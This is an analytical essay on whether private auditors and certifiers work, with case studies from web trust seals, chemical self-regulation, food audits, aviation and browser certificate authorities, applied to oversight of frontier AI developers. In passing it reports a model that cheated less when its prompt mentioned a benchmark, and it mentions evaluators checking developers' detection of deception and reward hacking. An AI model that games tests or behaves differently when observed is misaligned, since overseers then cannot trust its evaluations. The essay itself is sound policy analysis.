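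### A seal for untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe, a private certifier, for a seal vouching for their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

In the 2009 conference version of his paper, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that gave a new email address to each web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

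A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's criteria differed from TRUSTe's. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified but attracted so many bad ones that its members were still worse than average.

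TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behavior in the meantime. This fits his explanation that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later attracted less respectable ones.

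BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and assessed them in more detail. Three of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine was slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the program to new applicants.

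In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe, which had charged sites up to $7,999 a year, settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed review.

### Chemical companies that checked themselves

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety program, also attracted worse firms than average. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to join and follow more than 100 management practices. Until at least the late 1990s, companies assessed themselves and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, so the program wasn't certification. The association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

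King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and part of the industry. Companies in the program were dirtier on this measure than companies outside it, and they didn't improve faster after it began.

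In some of King and Lenox's analyses, members improved more slowly than other companies. The gap was no longer significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the program had made things worse. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly. But none of the analyses showed a benefit to members.

A typical member could still have called the program a success, because emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the period. Without data on other companies, nobody could have known that they were cutting emissions at least as fast. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it credited an evaluator for improvements that its competitors were also making.

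### High scores before disasters

Some certified firms have later sold products that killed people. In March 2008 the private inspection company AIB rated Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior", with 910 points out of 1,000. Another auditor gave the plant 91 out of 100 a month later. Within a year, salmonella from the company's peanut products had made at least 691 people ill, and officials linked at least nine deaths to the outbreak.

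AIB's inspector looked at staffing, building work and general hygiene. According to Food Engineering, both auditors noticed mold, maintenance problems and a lack of leadership on quality, but gave high scores anyway. Supermarket News reports that Kellogg, which had relied on AIB's audits, told Congress that the reports it received mentioned none of the hygiene problems regulators later described. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Under either one, a buyer who saw a score of 910 out of 1,000 had little reason to look further.

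The auditors also missed the salmonella, and they couldn't rely on their client to disclose it. CIDRAP's *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak* reports that emails published by a congressional subcommittee showed the company knew of positive salmonella tests while its head denied there had been any. Nestlé sent its own auditors in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from the company, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). In this case, a buyer's second-party audits worked better than the third-party ones.

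Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, scored 96 out of 100 on a third-party food safety audit in July 2011. Listeria on its melons then caused what the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2012) called the deadliest outbreak of foodborne illness in over 25 years. Meat+Poultry's *Third-party food safety audits under scrutiny* reports 146 illnesses and 30 deaths.

The auditor had given the packing house full marks for floors without standing water. Marler reports in *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found water pooling near the equipment about two months later. Conditions might have changed between the two visits, but other problems were part of the plant's normal operation. Just Food reports that the equipment was hard to clean and the washing water contained nothing to kill bacteria. The FDA had published draft guidance on handling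 melons in 2009, but the auditing firm didn't consider it. The firm's representative explained that "guidelines are opinions" while "regulations are law", according to CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*.

In August 2012 RINA, which had also certified the tanker Erika, certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi against SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers wages, hours, child labour, and health and safety. A local subcontractor had done the inspection. Auditors typically check documents, interview workers and tour the site. About three weeks after the certification, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court ruled in 2020 that arsonists had started it. An auditor couldn't have predicted arson, but should have noticed that workers lacked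 a safe way out.

These cases are useful mainly for showing how an audit can go wrong. They can't show how often audits fail. Suppose auditors approve 10,000 food plants and their work halves each plant's chance of a serious outbreak, from two in 1,000 a year to one in 1,000. About ten approved plants will still have an outbreak each year, and reporters will find a high audit score in each plant's files, but nobody will write about the ten outbreaks that the audits prevented.

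### What separated the better schemes

In its crash tests, IIHS measures something close to the harm it wants to prevent, a body hitting the inside of a car. Hospital inspectors look mostly at staffing, equipment and procedures. Responsible Care required companies to have a plan for reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. After the Jensen Farms outbreak, retailers planned to require auditors to swab food plants for bacteria, which is closer to a crash test. Measurements aren't enough if nobody rechecks them, as Gujarat's pollution auditors showed.

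The evidence on surprise inspections is mixed. AIB reportedly emailed Peanut Corporation's plant manager before an inspection, which gave the plant time to clean up. But *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Danish hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones, and the surprise inspections didn't uncover more problems. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

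*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares admissions at 1,984 hospitals during the week of a surprise Joint Commission inspection with admissions in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions in inspection weeks. Each hospital was compared with itself, so selection can't easily explain the result.

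The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left. The researchers found no significant change in infections or the other complications they measured, so it isn't clear what staff did differently. Hospital staff may behave better when they know they are being evaluated, much as Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. If so, an evaluator who stays at an AI company for months might do more good than one who visits for a week, unless the company's staff get used to being watched.

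Public scores give firms a reason to improve beyond a pass mark, provided the scores measure the right things. The peanut plant and the cantaloupe farm both had precise scores that meant very little. IIHS's ratings also distinguish less between cars when almost every car is rated good. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* reports that the risk of death was 30% lower in cars whose side pillar caved in 10 cm less, and that crash measurements still predicted deaths even though most cars were in the good range on most of them. IIHS introduced the corner test because nearly every car was passing its older frontal test.

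The schemes with the worst results had the weakest penalties. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years, and between January 2003 and Edelman's study it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything. A carmaker with a poor crash rating faces no formal penalty, but it may lose sales. Those who rely on an audit can also punish the auditor, as Costco did when it stopped accepting AIB's audits after the peanut recalls. Responsible Care later added a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

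No study separates these explanations. Crash ratings differ from Responsible Care in measurement, publicity and consequences at once, and cars are easier to test than chemical companies. A frontier AI certifier would be wise to copy all three from IIHS. Measurement would be the hardest to copy, because nobody has shown that good results on an AI safety test predict less harm the way good crash ratings predict fewer deaths.

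### What is known about AI developers

No published study has yet measured whether outside evaluation makes AI developers safer. New York's bias audits don't provide this evidence either, because so few employers published one. The closest evidence is a handful of changes that evaluators prompted. OpenAI said it fixed weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research had found in its monitoring, and Anthropic discovered a fourth security incident while collecting files for METR. Both cases suggest that evaluation can lead to repairs, but they don't show how much harm the repairs prevented.

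Selection is a problem here too, because a company that invites an evaluator in, as Anthropic did with METR, may already be more careful than one that doesn't. Incident counts, on the other hand, could make scrutiny look less effective than it is, because a developer under close scrutiny will probably find and report more incidents.

An experiment on frontier developers would be too small to settle much. Suppose researchers randomly chose three of six developers for outside evaluation, and all three then had better safety records than the other three. Even this result, the clearest possible, would happen by chance one time in 20 if evaluation had no effect.

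Certifiers of ordinary AI agents could learn more, because they can have many more clients. AIUC, for example, could test a random half of its new applicants immediately and the rest six months later. Just before AIUC tests the second group, people posing as customers could try to get harmful answers or private data from both groups' agents. If the agents AIUC had already tested did no better, its clients would have good reason to doubt that the testing was worth paying for.

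## Can private certification work without the state?

Private companies, like governments, can punish a bad certifier. Since 2017 the makers of web browsers have driven two well-known certifiers, Symantec and Entrust, out of the business of vouching for websites, without a court order or a new law. This is the best example supporters of purely private certification have. But the browser makers had advantages that are mostly missing in frontier AI, and several new laws and proposals combine private checkers with government powers.

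### How browser makers police web certificates

Someone who visits a bank's website needs to know that it belongs to the bank, so the site presents a digital certificate. In it, an organization called a certificate authority states that the holder of a certain cryptographic key controls that web address. Most certificate authorities are private. A browser accepts the certificate only if the browser's maker trusts the authority that issued it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (which makes Firefox) each keep their own list of trusted authorities.

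Certificate authorities have a conflict of interest, because website owners choose them and often pay them. They also pay the accounting firms that audit them every year. One bad authority can endanger every website, since browsers let almost any authority vouch for any address. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

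Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority sends each new certificate to several logs, which return signed receipts, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. If a log's operator deletes or alters an entry, outsiders can detect the mismatch. A bank that watches the logs can therefore find out within about a day if an authority has issued somebody else a certificate for the bank's address.

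In 2015 Google found a log entry showing that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first admitted to 23 improper test certificates, but further searches turned up more than 2,600. In March 2017 Google alleged that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Despite Symantec's objections, Google phased out Chrome's acceptance of certificates from Symantec's old system. By October 2018 Chrome accepted none of them, and Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

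Entrust committed a less dramatic offense in 2024, when it issued about 26,000 certificates that broke a technical rule. It resisted revoking them within the required five days because that would have disrupted its customers. Google cited years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, and nobody had to show that an attacker had exploited the faulty certificates. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates that November, Apple and Mozilla took similar steps, and Entrust sold its public certificate business.

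Browser makers have also disciplined the auditors. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after the office missed serious problems at WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic, and Google, Apple and Mozilla blocked the certificate. This precedent should appeal to people who distrust both governments and companies.

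### Does AI have anyone like the browser makers?

Cloud companies look the most similar to web browsers. Many businesses reach frontier models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and any of them could refuse to sell a model without a good certificate. But Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, and all three develop their own models. Google isn't perfectly neutral about web certificates either, because it runs its own certificate authority, though it lost little by dropping Symantec, whereas Amazon would damage its own investment by dropping Claude.

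A cloud company's refusal would also leave gaps. Developers reach huge numbers of people through their own apps, and some run their own data centers. No seller can withhold a model that its developer uses only internally. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can keep running it.

Insurers could refuse to cover uncertified systems, though some are trying to exclude AI risks altogether. Large buyers seem more promising, because they have already made SOC 2 reports hard to avoid for companies that sell them software. If big banks and hospitals demanded a certificate for every AI agent they bought, most makers would have to get one. Frontier developers are less exposed to this pressure. If a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, a bank that spends $50 million a year with it provides 0.1% of that revenue.

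Mistakes are also much easier to prove on the web. If the authority issues a certificate that the bank didn't ask for, the log shows that it was issued. But if a certifier wrongly passes a frontier model, there may be no public sign of the mistake until the model causes serious harm, and perhaps not even then.

A public log could still keep developers from quietly abandoning evaluations that are going badly, which companies in METR's study of early 2026 were free to do. This would require every evaluator to record the start of an evaluation, with a fingerprint of the model, before seeing any results. The log wouldn't show whether the evaluator's conclusions were right.

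Replacing a certificate is also easy on the web. Symantec issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in 2015, yet browser makers could remove Symantec because its customers could get certificates elsewhere, sometimes in minutes and for free. Because renewal is now largely automatic, browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Frequent renewal matters even more for frontier AI, but METR's last assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

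### When nobody can compel the developer

Without legal powers or a gatekeeper, a certifier depends on the developer at every stage. The developer can refuse access or limit it. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page. The investigators used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

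OpenAI's new program shows what voluntary access can achieve and how easily a company can narrow it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Transluce staff will work on site and judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its instructions or scoring instead of doing the task properly.

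NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but judged that the program plausibly satisfied the White House accord. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, and he hopes it will use the pilot as a step toward fuller access. If it doesn't, the evaluators can complain but can't make OpenAI grant them more access.

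A developer can also pick a lenient certifier, though the four evaluators OpenAI chose don't look lenient.

A developer can also ignore a certifier's bad verdict. Suppose a new model would bring in $12 billion a year, and a certifier wants another month of tests. The delay would cost the developer about $1 billion in sales. If the likely damage to its reputation is smaller than that, it will make more money by releasing the model now. Competition makes waiting harder, since customers may switch to a rival that didn't wait.

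Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, similarly said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). Among other things, she wants measurement standards, ways to warn affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Private groups could write the standards and arrange the warnings, but probably only a government could impose the duty on an unwilling company.

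### Boeing and the 45 officials

A government that keeps the final say but leaves the technical work to private bodies may lose the ability to judge that work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorized employees of aircraft makers to carry out some of its certification work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, according to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

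The FAA delegated more as the project went on. Early on, it let Boeing approve 28 of the 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016, Boeing had authority over 79 of 91, as the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft didn't know. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

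The people in Boeing's unit who checked the aircraft worked for Boeing, not a third party, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey perceived undue pressure. An outside certifier would have had more freedom to object. But the FAA's own weakness would have been just as serious, because officials who don't understand a system can't tell whether anyone else has checked it properly.

The FAA could not realistically have stopped delegating certification work to manufacturers. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over Boeing's certification unit but kept the delegation system.

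An AI regulator could rely on outsiders as the FAA does but staff itself differently. Suppose certifiers send it 20 reports on frontier models a year. If it chose four at random and repeated the most important tests with its own staff, each report would have a one in five chance of being rechecked, and the agency's engineers would stay in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can employ people who test frontier models, but such an institute is much harder to rebuild after its staff have left for the companies or the certifiers.

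Many government agencies never had this competence, which is a reason to start small teams now. A government that licenses certifiers for ten years before trying to hire its first engineers would have to rely on those certifiers to judge the candidates.

### What the new American rules require

| | Who must be checked | Who approves the checker | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed, by their own promise | Nobody, and each company hires its own | The company promises to fix the problem |
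| California's SB 813 | Nobody | A state agency, which can withdraw its approval | No automatic penalty, though a court may consider an audit |
| California's AB 1405 | Nobody, but it regulates those who audit compliance with state law | The auditor registers, and the state can remove it | The auditor suggests fixes in a report to the company |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer hires an independent auditor | The law has rules on publishing audit results |

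The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers the most important companies but has the least force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator hired by the company assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

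The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They will therefore help write the standards, choose who checks them, and decide what to do about the findings.

On December 3 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They are due to hire an external auditor by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date they should form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could keep this part of its promise just by signing a contract with an auditor by December 31.

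Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators, and METR is on both lists. METR could use what it learns at one company to ask better questions at the other. But if METR overlooks a problem, both companies' outside checks may miss it, and if a government stopped METR from working, two leading developers would lose an evaluator at once. It is less clear whom the other four companies will hire.

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September. News summaries make both laws sound stronger than they are. The enacted text of SB 813, available from CalMatters, requires the state's Government Operations Agency only to publish the application requirements and criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 2028, and to develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. The first approvals could come later, although the article on the California State Senate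 page says the state must certify IVOs by that date.

The agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and operates without depending on the company it assesses. Accenture might have trouble on the last point if it wanted to assess Anthropic as an IVO, because it uses Claude Code heavily. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

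SB 813 also requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may consult consumer and labor groups, but the law doesn't guarantee them a place. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the law no longer offers the protection from lawsuits that was meant to encourage them to do so.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) limits the term to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests whether a model can design a weapon might therefore not need to register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the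 rule more broadly, as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

Lawmakers deliberately chose the same definition for SB 813. An earlier version defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether a model met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. In the final version, the audit focuses on the company's procedures rather than the model, much as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

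To register under AB 1405, auditors describe their services, methods and credentials and pay a fee, but their skill isn't tested. They must follow rules on independence, may not audit their own work, and must tell the company what they couldn't assess because of missing evidence or access. That last rule would be useful for frontier evaluators too. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

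The enacted law has weaker rules on changing jobs than an earlier version did. It requires a person who worked for a company on the subject of an audit to wait twelve months before auditing it. The earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for twelve months after an audit, but the enacted law bars them only during the audit. Research on credit analysts suggests that lawmakers dropped the more valuable of the two restrictions.

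The state can still police auditors to some useful extent. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, auditors cannot legally punish employees who report it, and the agency can investigate. The agency can also remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem. Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for ten years, which would help an investigator. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from some of these requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

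Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. According to the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bill's wording, SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and the publication of results. Developers must also publish a safety framework and keep it current. The audits start in 2028, a year before California's register has to open. If Illinois accepted only auditors who met California's criteria, the two states together would have something close to a complete system. Virginia may add another version, since lawmakers there have asked a commission to recommend how to license IVOs.

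An audit of a company's framework could still miss a dangerous model, for the same reason as a management-system certificate.

### Proposals for a national system

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. A developer that dislikes its evaluators could no longer end the arrangement, which would deal with one of the main objections to voluntary access.

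Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) says that the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The court requirement protects developers from an official who merely dislikes them. But the developer would often hold the evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the government could not discipline a bad evaluator by revoking its license.

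The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was "not precise enough". If a federal law replaced Illinois' compulsory audits with weaker ones, AI firms could face less checking from 2028 than they would under the Illinois law.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 a standards body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It is powerful because federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. An AI body without those two features would resemble Responsible Care, the chemical industry's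 program, more than FINRA.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the most ambitious combination of public and private powers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack democratic legitimacy. Under their plan, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those results.

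Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these private regulators, but could choose which. Each regulator would develop its own rules and technology, and compete on price and quality. The government would watch the results and withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients caused too much harm. Officials would therefore need to measure outcomes well, but wouldn't need to know the best way to monitor 1,200 agents.

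Hadfield and Clark's plan meets several of the demands Bogen made of outside evaluation in general. A licensed regulator could make its clients fix faults, the law would settle who was responsible for what, and a company could leave one regulator only by joining another. Bogen also warned that outside checks can turn into a "checkbox exercise", citing problems in finance and aviation. Hadfield and Clark would reply that regulators judged on results have less reason to collect paperwork for its own sake.

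They also recognize that private regulators might compete by being lenient, as New York's garages did. Their answer is for the government to oversee the regulators and threaten to revoke their licenses. That should work if bad results appear quickly, as they might with self-driving cars. RAND researchers calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A large fleet can cover that distance in a few years or less.

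Catastrophes from frontier AI are too rare to show whether a regulator is doing its job. Suppose the government wants less than one catastrophe per 1,000 years of a model's use, and 20 models are in use at any time. To confirm this by the same 95% standard, it would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which would take 150 years. A careless regulator could collect fees for as long as it existed without the government getting statistical proof against it.

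Governments could instead judge private regulators on something more frequent, such as minor incidents or the share of planted faults the regulators find, which seems much more practical. But officials would then need to know which minor incidents predict disasters, and that requires some of the expertise the plan was meant to make unnecessary. Bogen is right that the plan must include measurement standards. Regulatory markets look workable now for common harms, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot, but premature for the dangers for which people most want a certifier.

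Clark's company would be among the first customers of such a market. That is a good reason to let someone other than AI developers decide what results the government should demand, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Does public approval bring the distrust back?

A certifier that needs government approval might seem useless to people who distrust the government, since officials could approve friendly certifiers or threaten one that refused to certify a company they favored.

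Still, approving certifiers is a different job from judging models. An agency can publish its criteria in advance, give reasons for each decision, and let a rejected applicant go to court. It would also make fewer decisions. Five certifiers with five-year licenses would need about one renewal a year, while six developers might release dozens of models. Reporters and judges could examine each decision closely, although each would matter more.

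AIPI's poll of likely voters showed that the public doesn't reject government involvement outright. Even kosher agencies left the worst frauds to prosecutors and courts. Distrust of officials is a reason to limit what they decide, but the power to compel access and penalize lying is hard to get without the state.

Dividing the approval of certifiers among several governments would help. Suppose three governments judge certifiers independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad one. If one approval is enough, a bad certifier has about a 27% chance of getting in. If two are required, the chance is 2.8%. Requiring two approvals also protects a good certifier from a hostile government. If each government has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good certifier, the certifier has a 2.8% chance of falling short of two approvals, compared with 27% if it needed all three.

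These figures assume that the governments err independently, and companies would try to prevent that by lobbying all three. But California, Illinois and the European Union are unlikely to want to please the same people as the White House. Browser makers already work in a similar way, since a certificate authority that satisfies Google must still satisfy Apple and Mozilla.

Those who rely on certificates should also stay free to reject a government-approved certifier. The EU limited that freedom on the web in 2024 by requiring browsers to recognize certain certificates from state-supervised authorities, with an exception for security breaches. Hundreds of researchers had objected that this would make it harder for browser makers to protect users. If a law made hospitals and insurers accept every approved AI certifier, one captured agency could force a bad certifier on all of them.
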